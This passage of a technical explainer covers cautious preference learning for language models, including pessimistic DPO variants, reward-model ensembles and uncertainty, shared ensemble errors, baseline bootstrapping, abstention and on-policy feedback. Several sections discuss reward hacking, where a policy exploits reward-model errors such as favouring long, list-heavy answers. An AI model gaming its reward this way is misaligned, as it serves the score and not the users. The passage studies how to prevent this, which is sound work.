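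POWER doesn't prevent Type II errors, and in the example for that type it loses more than 0.2. Rashidinejad and Tian therefore let the preference labels change during training. Each label starts at 1, meaning full trust in the person's choice. For a pair that people compared once, the label then moves at every step towards the model's current probability that the winner is better:

new label = (1 − γ) · old label + γ · σ(model's current reward difference)

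Suppose the starting model gives the winner a 20% chance and γ is 0.1. If the model hardly changes, the label falls to about 0.30 after 20 steps, and the pair soon stops affecting training. If the pair makes up a large share of the log, the model shifts towards the observed preference before the label can fall. The trained model therefore follows people's choices where the log has many comparisons and stays close to the starting model elsewhere.

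Rashidinejad and Tian prove this for a simple setting in which each response has its own parameter. Almost every pair in a language model's log appears only once, so no pair is common by this count. Whether similar pairs reinforce each other depends on how the model generalises, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Their experiments used 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models and two logs, of about 7,000 and 61,000 comparisons. Each log had one version with responses written by other models and another in which the starting model wrote several responses to each prompt and a reward model picked the best and worst. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0. POWER-DL is POWER with changing ("dynamic") labels, and SimPO uses no reference model and divides log-probabilities by length.

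| Method | Small log, other models | Small log, own responses | Large log, other models | Large log, own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.0% | 33.4% | 4.8% | 33.4% |
| DPO | 18.5% | 40.9% | 22.5% | 44.2% |
| DPO with imitation | 18.3% | 39.9% | 19.1% | 46.0% |
| χPO | 11.1% | 42.1% | 13.2% | 44.3% |
| SimPO | 25.4% | 43.2% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| POWER | 29.6% | 43.5% | 23.7% | 46.9% |
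| POWER-DL | 31.5% | 47.2% | 27.0% | 49.0% |

χPO assumes that the starting model wrote the responses, and its results fit that assumption well. It did about as well as DPO or slightly better when the starting model had written them, and much worse when other models had. The imitation loss made little consistent difference.

POWER-DL did best in all four columns, and the changing labels added 2 to 4 points to POWER. It is less clear how much of the rest of the gain comes from caution about coverage, because SimPO, which also divides by length but has no protection against either type of error, beat DPO by almost 7 points on the small log from other models. On school mathematics problems, though, SimPO sometimes made the starting model considerably worse, while POWER-DL roughly preserved the model's performance or improved it by up to 7 points.

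## Can a reward model's own uncertainty be used to hold a policy back?

KL and chi-squared penalties limit how far a policy moves from its starting point, whether or not the reward scores favoring the move are reliable. A developer who knew which scores to distrust could lower only those. A reward model normally gives only a single score, so developers often train several models and use their disagreement as a margin of error. This catches mistakes that differ from model to model, but when all the models make the same mistake, they agree, and the policy can exploit it as easily as if there were only one.

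### Disagreement as a margin of error

Several reward models trained for the same task form an ensemble. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways of measuring reward uncertainty, describes ensembles as the most common approach. The members start from different random settings, and some developers also train each one on its own random resample of the log. The average of their scores serves as the estimate and their standard deviation u as the uncertainty, which gives

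lower bound = average score − k · u(x, y)

for a multiplier k that the developer chooses.

If each member averages the ratings in its own resample of the three-reply log, the scores across many members have a standard deviation of about 0.016 for A, 0.045 for B and 0.18 for C. The scores differ most for C, the reply with the fewest records. But this disagreement would be zero if users had accepted C all five times, as would a standard error calculated from the ratings. It would also be zero without resampling, because every member would average the same five ratings and score C at 0.80.

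Neural networks can disagree even about responses that nobody rated, because different random starting points lead them to generalise differently. *UNIQ* (2026), a paper on offline reinforcement learning, notes that disagreement is low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones, but that its scale depends on the task. A value of k that suits one log may therefore be far too small for another.

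Training and running five large reward models costs about five times as much as training and running one. Many developers therefore share one pretrained language model across the ensemble and train only a small final part, or a small set of added weights, for each member. This saves money, but the members can no longer disagree because of differences in pretraining.

### Three rules and one formula

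*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) compares three rules that Coste and colleagues introduced in 2023 for combining an ensemble's scores into one: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. Suppose five models score replies B and C as follows.

| Reply | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance rule, λ = 1 | Variance rule, λ = 2 |
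|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.74, 0.72, 0.75, 0.70, 0.73 | 0.728 | 0.70 | 0.728 | 0.727 |
| C | 0.90, 0.85, 0.88, 0.86, 0.40 | 0.778 | 0.40 | 0.733 | 0.688 |

The mean picks C, which users accept only 40% of the time, and the minimum picks B. The variance rule picks C if λ is below about 1.1 and B if it is higher. That threshold depends on the units. If the same models scored replies out of 10, the means would be 10 times larger but the variances 100 times larger, and a λ of 0.2 would be enough to pick B.

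Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. They treat the score of a response as uncertain, with a distribution p that the ensemble approximates. An imagined opponent may replace p with another distribution to lower the average score, but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The lowest possible total of score and payment is

r̃(x, y) = −β · log( average of e^(−r/β) over the models )

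The opponent reaches it by weighting each model in proportion to e^(−r/β). At β = 0.25, the model that scores C at 0.40 gets 62% of the weight instead of 20%. When β is very large, the penalty for changing the weights keeps them almost equal, so the formula gives a value close to the mean. As β approaches zero, that penalty disappears and the result approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus variance/(2β), which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

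| β | Matching λ | C's score, full formula | C's score, variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.736 | 0.733 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.684 | 0.688 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.557 | 0.553 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.480 | 0.328 |

B's score stays between 0.72 and 0.73 throughout. In the last row, the variance rule scores C lower than any of the five models does, which the full formula can never do. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because it is hard to estimate much about a distribution's shape beyond its variance from a handful of scores. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% of the true value.

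The same β can also set the strength of the KL penalty on the policy, which avoids tuning a second parameter, though the two need not be equal. Suppose all five models score A at 0.63 and β is 0.02. A policy trained on the mean scores gives C 37% of the time, and its true acceptance rate is 58%. A policy trained on the full formula almost never gives C, gives B 91% of the time, and has a true acceptance rate of 69%. The best KL setting for the observed acceptance rates reached only 64%. Directly lowering C's score makes a weaker KL penalty safe, but only because one of the five models happened to score C correctly.

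Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian derivation leads to the cautious formula with its signs reversed, so that uncertainty raises a score. The cautious version follows only if the developer wants protection against the worst case. They ran no new experiments. They also report an earlier finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that using an ensemble's minimum score can do worse than using its mean when the ensemble is too small or its members too similar. The minimum then discards most of the information in the scores and adds little protection.

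### Worst cases over a whole set of models

The true reward may be lower than all five models estimate. A confidence set avoids this problem by including every reward model that fits the logged comparisons almost as well as the best-fitting one. As in the pessimistic method for edit costs, the developer then picks the policy whose worst-case reward across the set is highest. If the set contains the true reward model, the earlier proof for lower confidence bounds applies.

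Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, describe a line of theory, including a 2023 paper by Zhu and colleagues, that learns a reward and its uncertainty from comparisons and then maximises the reward minus the uncertainty. The usual calculation treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features of a response. If φ lists those features, the margin is proportional to

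√( φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ )

where Σ measures how much each feature varied within the logged comparisons. Suppose 400 comparisons involve responses that differ by one unit of length and nothing else, while four involve responses that differ by one unit of politeness. The margin for a unit of politeness is then ten times the margin for a unit of length. Barla and colleagues regard such methods as provably robust but rarely applicable, because the formula gives little guidance for modern language models.

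Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, model reward using features from a pretrained model with its final layer removed, and let people differ in how reliably they choose the better response. They use the resulting confidence intervals in best-of-N selection, returning the response with the highest lower bound instead of the highest score. They prove that the expected loss shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, and report that the rule can improve on ordinary best-of-N selection. The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, so the intervals leave out any error that arises because people care about something those features don't capture.

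Developers can also make the reward model itself cautious. Hahami and colleagues mention a 2025 method that fine-tunes a reward model to be pessimistic, so the scores the policy receives are already conservative.

### Opponents that the log doesn't cover

*Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) extends the worst-case approach to preference models, which predict how often people would prefer one response to another without scoring each response. A policy's value is then the chance that its response is preferred to an opponent policy's. The simplest cautious objective is to maximize this chance against the least favourable opponent, under the least favourable preference model that still fits the log.

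That objective can favour untested responses. Suppose people always prefer y₁ to y₂, and the log has no comparisons involving y₃. A policy that always gives y₁ might lose every time, because the opponent can choose y₃ and the log doesn't rule out that people always prefer y₃ to y₁. A policy that splits evenly between y₁ and y₃ wins at least 25% of the time, counting a draw between identical responses as half a win. No other policy has a better worst case, so an objective meant to be cautious selects a policy that gives an untested response half the time.

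Gupta and colleagues therefore allow only opponents that the log covers. If the opponent can choose only y₁ or y₂, the best policy always gives y₁. They prove that, against any covered policy, the trained policy satisfies

chance of winning ≥ 1/2 − 2√(C · ε)

ε limits the average disagreement between preference models that fit the log, measured on pairs of responses from the logging policy. C limits how poorly the log may cover an opponent, and every policy with importance weights up to √C qualifies. With weights up to 10 and ε at 0.0001, the trained policy wins at least 30% of the time against these opponents. Raising that to 45% requires an ε sixteen times smaller. Huang and colleagues proved that single-policy guarantees are impossible when preferences can be cyclic, but the guarantee here doesn't cover opponents outside the log's coverage.

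The exact problem is too hard to solve when the policy is a language model. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm, pessimistic preference-based policy optimization (P3O), approximates it by training two models against each other. The policy learns to write responses that beat those of an opponent, which is a moving average of its own earlier versions. The preference model learns to favour the opponent, with a penalty for departing from its original predictions on familiar responses. If the policy drifts towards a kind of response that nobody compared, the preference model can rate it lower with little penalty. A simpler version, PRPO, replaces the preference model with a reward model.

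P3O and PRPO were tested on summaries of Reddit posts and on an assistant task with 8-billion-parameter models, using Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge. Long training made DPO worse, but not P3O or PRPO. Both also did better than REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for training against a fixed reward model. On the assistant task, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA, a preference-based method without pessimism, produced answers about 40–50% longer than those of P3O and PRPO, and almost all of REINFORCE's answers became lists. The judge rated Nash-EMA's long answers highly, but P3O and PRPO beat them easily when conciseness was added to the judging criteria.

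These tests provide little direct evidence for the restriction on opponents. Gupta and colleagues switched off the term that pulls the opponent towards logged responses, because their reference model was already similar to the logging policy. A small experiment with three responses did include the term, which protected the policy when the rare response was bad, but methods without pessimism could do better when the rare response was truly the best.

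### Caution without knowing who wrote the log

χPO needs the starting model to have written the logged responses. Barla and colleagues remove this requirement with pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization (PEPO). They split the comparisons into L separate parts and train a DPO-style policy on each part. To generate a response, they combine the policies by taking the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

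π_out(y|x) is proportional to min over ℓ of π_ℓ(y|x)

The exact formula also puts the policies on a common scale before comparing them. In DPO, a policy's probabilities imply rewards, so the lowest probability corresponds to the lowest implied reward in the ensemble. The table shows what might happen if L is 3 and the one correction of reply C falls into the third part.

| Reply | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Average | Minimum, rescaled |
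|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| B | 25% | 30% | 80% | 45% | 71% |
| C | 70% | 65% | 5% | 47% | 14% |

A language model has too many possible responses to rescale all their probabilities. PEPO can instead draw a response from one policy and keep it with a probability equal to its lowest probability under any of the policies, divided by its probability under the one it was drawn from. In this example PEPO keeps 35% of draws, so it needs about three per answer, and it needs more when the policies' probabilities differ more.

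The procedure does not use the logging policy's probabilities. If a response is rare in the log, each part contains few comparisons with it, so chance affects the results differently in each part and the policies disagree, regardless of who wrote the responses. The theory also includes a correction for small counts, which has the same effect as adding two losses to a response's record. Four wins in five comparisons then count as four in seven, or 57%, while 720 wins in 900 still count as about 80%.

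Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee, but only for a finite list of prompts and responses. Their bound on the loss grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, so it is too large to be useful for free text. For one prompt, three replies and a 5% risk of failure, the theorem requires 19 policies, though two or three were enough in their experiments.

Those experiments used UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons between responses from many language models, including GPT-4. DPO's win rates rose for a few epochs and then fell sharply, while PEPO's levelled off. The next table gives each method's win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, at its best epoch.

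| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% ± 1.5 | 70.7% ± 1.6 | 69.7% ± 1.6 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% ± 1.2 | 82.8% ± 1.3 | 72.4% ± 1.6 |

The results fit the theory, since the starting models hadn't written the logged responses. But these win rates alone don't show how much the minimum rule contributed, because combining several models often helps even without caution. PEPO's figures also come from a faster version that takes the minimum at each token instead of over the whole response. Adding more policies than necessary made two of the models worse, since each policy then had fewer comparisons to learn from. PEPO also has to run every policy to generate an answer, and it doesn't produce a single model that developers could train further.

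### Calibrating the uncertainty

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ensemble with one reward model that predicts a range of ratings for each response. It then calibrates the ranges by adjusting them until they contain the intended 90% of a set of held-out ratings, a technique called conformal calibration.

One test of whether the uncertainty is informative measures prediction error on the half of the test responses with the lowest uncertainty. The table gives the mean squared errors. Its first column is for an ordinary reward model on a random half of the test responses.

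| Data set | No uncertainty | Ensemble | Calibrated ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.611 | 0.433 | 0.387 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.481 | 0.473 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.173 | 0.110 | 0.013 |

The ensemble's disagreement is informative, and the calibrated ranges are more so, though part of the difference may come from better predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates. All the test responses come from the same data sets as the training responses, but a policy that is learning to exploit the reward model produces different ones.

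The 90% guarantee holds only on average, over responses like those used for calibration. In the three-reply log, ranges that always contained the ratings of A and B but never those of C would still meet it, because they would contain 99.5% of all ratings. Pan and colleagues prove a stronger result for individual responses, but it assumes that the predicted ranges become accurate everywhere, which is unlikely where data are thin. They acknowledge that the ranges may be unreliable if the policy's responses shift a lot.

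The paper proposes using the reward model's uncertainty ranges in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response's score with the average for several responses to the same prompt. In its example, a concise and useful response scores 8, a repetitive one scores 20, and the average of four responses is 9. GRPO would therefore make the useful response less likely and the repetitive one much more likely. The proposed method multiplies each response's influence by a weight that approaches zero as that response's range widens, which removes most of the push towards the repetitive response. But the formula keeps the unweighted average of 9, so the useful response still counts as below average. The reported tests cover only the reward model, so they don't show whether a policy trained this way exploits it less.

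*RewardUQ* tests both calibration and accuracy. It counts a comparison as confident only if the two responses' ranges don't overlap, and it penalises confident errors. With margins of one standard deviation, C's range in the five-model example runs from 0.57 to 0.99 and contains all of B's, so the ensemble isn't confident that C is better. In *RewardUQ*'s experiments, the model's size and starting point mattered most, and most earlier work might have done better by starting from a model already trained to score responses. That may improve accuracy, but if all the ensemble members start from the same scoring model, they may also share its errors.

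Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, get a warning signal without an ensemble. They train a reward model to keep only information that helps predict people's preferences. Across four language models and 15 data sets, responses that exploited the reward model lay far from the starting model's responses in the reward model's internal representation. They penalise the policy for this distance during training and use the share of outliers to decide when to stop. Because they measure distance from the starting model's responses and not from the logged ones, the signal can miss responses that the log covers poorly when another model wrote the log, as the KL penalty can.

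### Mistakes that every model shares

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) summarises experiments from 2023 in which ensembles often reduced overoptimization, where true quality falls while the learned score keeps rising. However, all members of an ensemble still missed some of the same faults in responses. Ensembles worked better when their members already differed before reward training than when they differed only through chance during it.

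*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that as the number of reward models n grows, the policy trained on their average score approaches the policy trained on the average of infinitely many, at a rate of 1/√n. Adding models eventually stops helping because independent errors cancel in the average, but any error the training process tends to produce remains. A weak KL penalty makes the remaining error much more harmful. If all the models overrate a response by 0.1, training multiplies its probability, relative to a correctly scored response, by an extra factor of e^(0.1/β), where β is the penalty's weight. This factor is 2.7 at β = 0.1 and 148 at β = 0.02.

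Disagreement can even fall as the danger rises. Suppose J models have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. Afrin and Shihab give two formulas:

variance of the average error = σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

expected disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

With five reward models whose errors each have variance σ² = 1, raising the correlation ρ between those errors from 0 to 0.9 lowers the models' disagreement from 0.8 to 0.08 but raises the variance of their average error from 0.2 to 0.92. A developer who looked only at disagreement would think the ensemble had become ten times more reliable.

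The first formula also implies that an ensemble of J models with correlation ρ is equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. If every pair of models is equally correlated, ρ is about 0.56, and even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. Afrin and Shihab also cite a 2026 paper by Kohli that treats nine language-model judges as equivalent to two independent votes.

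They then tested whether a more cautious rule for combining scores helps a real ensemble choose correct answers. Five models scored 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote the answers, and only about 3% were correct. A perfect rule would have found a correct answer to 44 of the problems. The mean found 12, while the minimum and a rule that penalises uncertainty each found 13. The best single model, chosen on other problems, found 9. On average, five models together outperformed one by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. In this small test on one task, the choice of rule mattered less than what the five models had in common.

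Whether disagreement reveals thin coverage therefore depends on why the models are wrong. Reply C looked good because of a few lucky ratings, and models trained on different parts of the log will disagree about how good it is. But suppose longer responses usually won the logged comparisons, and no logged response exceeded 300 words. Every model may learn that longer is better and give a high score to a 2,000-word response. The models would then agree about a response unlike anything in the log, because they all extend the same pattern. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which the estimated uncertainty of language reward models was only weakly related to their errors.

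Analyzing the scores alone cannot reveal a mistake that every reward model in the ensemble shares. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that adding any amount to a response's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Detecting the mistake takes outside evidence, such as new human ratings or an exact check of the answer. Another automatic judge is a poor substitute. When they compared two judges from outside the ensemble, the judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

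## What can be done besides scoring thinly covered responses lower?

Confidence bounds, penalties and ensembles make a policy less likely to choose responses with little logged feedback. A developer can also leave decisions to the old system or a person when feedback is thin, or have the policy choose between broad kinds of responses instead of exact texts. Both options give up some possible improvement. Collecting the missing feedback avoids that loss, but it exposes people to responses that may be bad.

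### Keeping the old policy where records are few

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposes a rule called SPIBB. The learner counts how often each action appears in the log in each situation. If the count is below a minimum N, the new policy gives that action the same probability as the old policy did. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with a count of at least N.

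In the three-reply log, with a minimum of 30, or any other from 6 to 95, C keeps its 0.5% share and the other 99.5% goes to B. The true acceptance rate is then 69.9%, compared with 63.6% for the old policy. With a minimum of 5 or less, C qualifies and the policy always gives C. Above 95, B no longer qualifies and the policy stays the same as the old one. Unlike the propensity thresholds in feasible treatment rules, a minimum count lets C qualify once the log is large enough.

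A variant lets the policy lower the probability of a rarely logged action but not raise it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) explains that this removes such an action altogether if it looks worse than the alternatives. The variant did better in most of Laroche and colleagues' experiments, but only the original rule has a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is no more than ζ below the old one's, where

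ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) · √( (2/N) · log(2SK · 2^S/δ) ) − estimated improvement

S is the number of situations, K is the number of actions, and V is the largest possible total reward. γ sets how much later rewards count and is zero for a single decision. For the three-reply log with N = 30 and δ = 0.05, ζ is about 2.3, although no policy can lose more than 1. If the estimated improvement stayed the same, ζ would reach zero at a minimum count of about 19,000, and the log would need about 200,000 requests for B to appear that often.

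*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) explains how to derive the minimum count from an allowed loss and a confidence level. But *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the guarantee requires a lot of data for each action in each situation, so practitioners typically set the count by hand. The theory also assumes that the old policy collected the log, that its probabilities are known, and that the number of situations is finite.

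*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) has a simpler safety argument. The learner considers every model of the world that fits the log and picks the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the old one. The old policy is also a candidate, and its improvement over itself is zero in every model, so the chosen policy's worst-case improvement can't be negative. If the true model is among the models considered, the new policy is at least as good as the old one. However, finding this policy is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known.

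Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a 5 × 5 grid that a learner must cross, where a quarter of moves go in the wrong direction. They generated 100,000 logs and measured the average result and the worst 1%. A greedy learner beat the old policy on average but fairly often learned a disastrous one, because even large logs contained some actions only once or twice. A method that maximised its worst-case value stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal. SPIBB's worst results were almost always at least as good as the old policy.

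In other simulations, the benefit depended on the quality of the old policy. When the old policy was poor, the greedy learner improved on it safely, while SPIBB was too cautious with small logs. When it was already very good, only SPIBB and its variant were safe in the worst 1% of runs.

A language model almost never writes the same text 30 times, so requiring a minimum count for each exact text would leave the old model unchanged. In a helicopter simulation, Laroche and colleagues avoided a similar problem by counting records from nearby situations as partial records. To do this for text, a developer needs a way to measure how similar responses are.

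### Abstaining and deferring to a person

A policy can also abstain. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, a policy that abstains from choosing between two treatments receives their average value plus a small bonus p. Abstaining therefore scores higher than choosing the better treatment when the two differ by less than 2p. The learner uses half the log to find the policy with the highest estimated value and all the policies whose estimates are nearly as high. It makes each of these abstain wherever it disagrees with the top policy, then uses the other half of the log to choose among them. The guarantee for this step still requires that every kind of person had a reasonable chance of getting either treatment in the log.

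When deployed, the old policy handles the cases where the new one abstains. The method tests this combination on separate data and accepts it only if the lower confidence bound on its improvement is above zero. If the test fails, the method tries again with a larger bonus, so the new policy abstains more and the combination is closer to the old policy. In simulations, the method stayed within its 5% error limit. It found improvements more often than the alternatives with at least 1,000 records, but testing a single greedy policy worked better with 500 or fewer.

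Such a test is hard to pass with the three-reply log. The SPIBB policy has an estimated improvement of 0.096 over the old policy. With plain weighting, the standard error is 0.083 and the 95% lower bound is −0.04, so the old policy stays. A doubly robust estimate with an accurate outcome model reduces the standard error to 0.043 and raises the bound to 0.025, enough to pass. But the test should use only records that weren't used to choose the policy. If half the log were held out for the test and had the same acceptance rates, the bound would be −0.004, and the SPIBB policy would narrowly fail despite being better.

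Another option is to pass difficult cases to a person. If people made the logged decisions, the log covers this option very well, because a person already decided every case in it. *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback* (2021) and *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) use records of past decisions to learn which cases should go to an algorithm and which to a person.

This works only if people keep deciding as they did before. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) points out that methods of this kind treat the person as a fixed decision maker who doesn't learn. Someone who now sees only the hard cases may decide differently. An assistant wrote every reply in the three-reply log, so we can't tell from it whether a person would have done better.

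Developers can also reward a model for falling back during training, but the size of the reward is hard to set. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), a model in a simulated maze could head for a goal or fall back to a safe square. With a fixed reward of 0.1 for the safe square, the model stopped falling back and made many errors. With any tested reward of 0.3 or more, it always fell back. With a reward of 0.2, close to its initial success rate, it still succeeded sometimes but soon stopped improving. The paper therefore also tests a reward that changes with the model's current success rate.

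### Choosing a strategy instead of a text

*Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of unique texts by grouping them. Its method, PolicyLift, first trains a network to sort logged texts into a few strategies. For headlines, one strategy might be to summarise the article and another to withhold a key detail. Training favours groupings that help predict people's reactions and penalises strategies that are rare or appear mainly in certain situations.

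In each situation, the learner then picks the strategy with the highest predicted outcome among those the old system used there with probability at least τ, which was 0.03 in the experiments. To produce a text, PolicyLift runs the old system repeatedly and returns the first text that belongs to the chosen strategy.

Repeated sampling preserves the strategy's value because the old system still writes the texts. Suppose that, for one strategy, the old system writes one text three-quarters of the time and another the rest of the time, and users accept the first 80% of the time and the second 40%. The strategy's acceptance rate is then 70%. Repeated sampling discards only texts from other strategies, so the three-to-one mix and the 70% rate stay the same. A new generator that wrote both texts equally often would reach only 60%.

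The importance weights also become manageable. For a text y that belongs to strategy c,

w(x, y) = [π(c|x) · π₀(y|x, c)] / [π₀(c|x) · π₀(y|x, c)] = π(c|x) / π₀(c|x) ≤ 1/τ

With τ = 0.03, no weight exceeds about 33, however long the text is.

PolicyLift generates an average of 1/π₀(c|x) texts for each one it returns, which is at most 33 here. If we treat each reply in the three-reply log as a strategy, the threshold excludes C, and B takes an average of 10.5 attempts. In one test, Schweisthal and colleagues returned an ordinary text from the old system if the chosen strategy hadn't appeared after 20 attempts. With that limit, B would fail to appear 14% of the time, and the true acceptance rate would be 69.1% instead of 70%. A strategy at the threshold would fail to appear 54% of the time. Only removing the limit preserves the policy's value exactly, although the limit just moves the policy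 back towards the old one.

The experiments tested the method on artificial numeric data, on headlines for real articles with simulated reactions, and on sentences about films, scored by a model trained on real users' ratings. The table shows the average improvement over the old system across five runs, with standard errors, for four ways of forming eight strategies.

| Grouping | Artificial data | Headlines | Films |
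|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyLift | 0.158 ± 0.008 | 0.048 ± 0.010 | 0.133 ± 0.003 |
| Predicts reactions only | 0.155 ± 0.008 | 0.006 ± 0.003 | 0.150 ± 0.028 |
| Groups similar texts | 0.002 ± 0.004 | 0.022 ± 0.000 | 0.090 ± 0.004 |
| Random | 0.005 ± 0.004 | 0.040 ± 0.008 | 0.012 ± 0.002 |

The film results are the most convincing. The average score rose from 0.103 to 0.236, about as high as with two methods that were also given the prompt that produced each sentence. The headline results are harder to interpret. According to the paper's theory, a grouping unrelated to people's reactions can't improve a policy, yet random groups produced most of PolicyLift's gain, so something other than the learned strategies probably contributed to it.

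A separate calculation on the artificial data shows why the old system should write the texts. In a version where the exact action within a strategy mattered a lot, repeated sampling improved on the old system by 0.62, while a newly trained generator following the same strategies did 2.17 worse than the old system.

PolicyLift needs some variety in the old system's outputs. In another artificial test, the old system used one strategy 91% of the time and each of the other seven 1.25% of the time. All seven fell below the threshold, and the possible improvement with the true strategies dropped from 0.62 to 0.04. A system that always writes its most probable response, like the one that wrote the drafts in the user-edit experiment, gives PolicyLift no alternatives to choose from. Developers also have to keep the old system running. PolicyLift doesn't look for the best text within a strategy.

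A strategy can still be chosen by chance. In 1,000 records of one kind of request, a strategy with a propensity of 0.03 appears in about 30, which gives a margin of error of 0.26 by the Hoeffding formula used earlier. PolicyLift picks the strategy with the highest prediction without subtracting this margin, so a developer with a small log may want to subtract it.

### Collecting new feedback

A modest number of new trials can establish how good reply C is, which no method for reusing the log can do. C's Hoeffding margin falls to 0.1 after about 205 trials. Reaching that number would take 41,000 replies at the old rate of use, or 4,100 if the assistant deliberately gave C to 5% of users. Fewer trials may be enough to rule C out. If its observed rate settles at 0.40, its upper bound falls below B's lower bound after about 57 trials.

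For language models, developers can collect comparisons of the current model's own responses, retrain it on them and repeat. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse this process for DPO in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* and find that each round can improve the coverage of the next, because a model closer to the best policy writes more of the responses that policy would give.

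Leaving out constants, their bound on the error after a round is √(C/n), where n is the number of comparisons in the round. C is a coefficient for coverage before the round, based on features of the responses. When the policy is at distance r from the best policy, C is at most e^(2r). The table sets C to that maximum and assumes a starting distance of 3 and 1,000 comparisons per round.

| Round | Error before | Coverage coefficient | Error after |
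|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 403 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 3.6 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 1.1 | 0.034 |

By the same formula, 3,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses would leave an error of 0.37, about eleven times as large. An offline learner needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons to reach an error of ε, where C is the starting coefficient. Retraining in rounds needs about C · ln(R/ε) or R²/ε², whichever is larger, where R is an upper limit on the starting distance. For C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, retraining in rounds needs roughly 3,900 comparisons, compared with 100,000 for the offline learner.

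The first round still has to be large enough. With only 40 comparisons per round, the error bound in the example would rise from 3 to 3.2, and the process would never get started. The process also can't collect feedback on responses the model never writes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes training on a model's own outputs, which corrects what it does, from training on outside examples, which can introduce behaviour it wouldn't reliably produce. Users' edits are one source of such examples.

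Kim and colleagues also propose a way to remove the dependence on starting coverage. They draw half of each batch from the current model and half from a fixed distribution, calculated in advance so that the comparisons are informative about every feature of the responses. In theory, two rounds are then enough. But the method requires known features and a separate calculation for every prompt, and by design it includes responses that the model might rarely write.

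In tests, ordinary retraining in rounds improved both summaries of Reddit posts and general chat. For summaries, DPO with new comparisons improved over five rounds, while repeated training on the first batch soon stopped helping and then made the model worse. For chat, the starting model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 32.0%. Three passes over a fixed set of comparisons raised it to 41.3%, whereas three rounds with new comparisons raised it to 45.4%.

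Reward models chose the preferred responses in these experiments, so the results don't show what new human feedback would add. As Kim and colleagues point out, the trained model takes on the preferences of whoever or whatever supplies the labels. A reward model trained on the old log will repeat its mistakes when it labels new responses, so correcting them requires outside evidence such as human ratings.

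Repeated training can also weaken the KL penalty. REBEL, a method that learns from differences in reward scores, penalises distance from the previous round's model instead of the original one. Kim and colleagues show that K rounds of this have the same effect as one round with the penalty divided by K, so with enough rounds the policy gives only the highest-scoring response. In their chat test, REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% after three rounds and fell to 42.9% after five. A version that corrects for earlier rounds kept improving and reached 44.1%.

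### When experiments on people are unacceptable

Giving reply C to 200 more users would lead to about 60 more corrections than giving them B. For email drafts, finding out whether C is any good is worth the extra corrections. If the replies were treatment decisions and a correction meant serious harm, the same experiment would seriously harm about 60 more patients.

Live trials are hard to justify when the harm can't be undone or when results arrive too late to stop the trial. Laroche and colleagues note that the outcome of a clinical or agricultural treatment may take years to assess, and that developers can't quickly update software running on many separate devices. In either case, a bad policy could stay in use for a long time and do irreversible damage.

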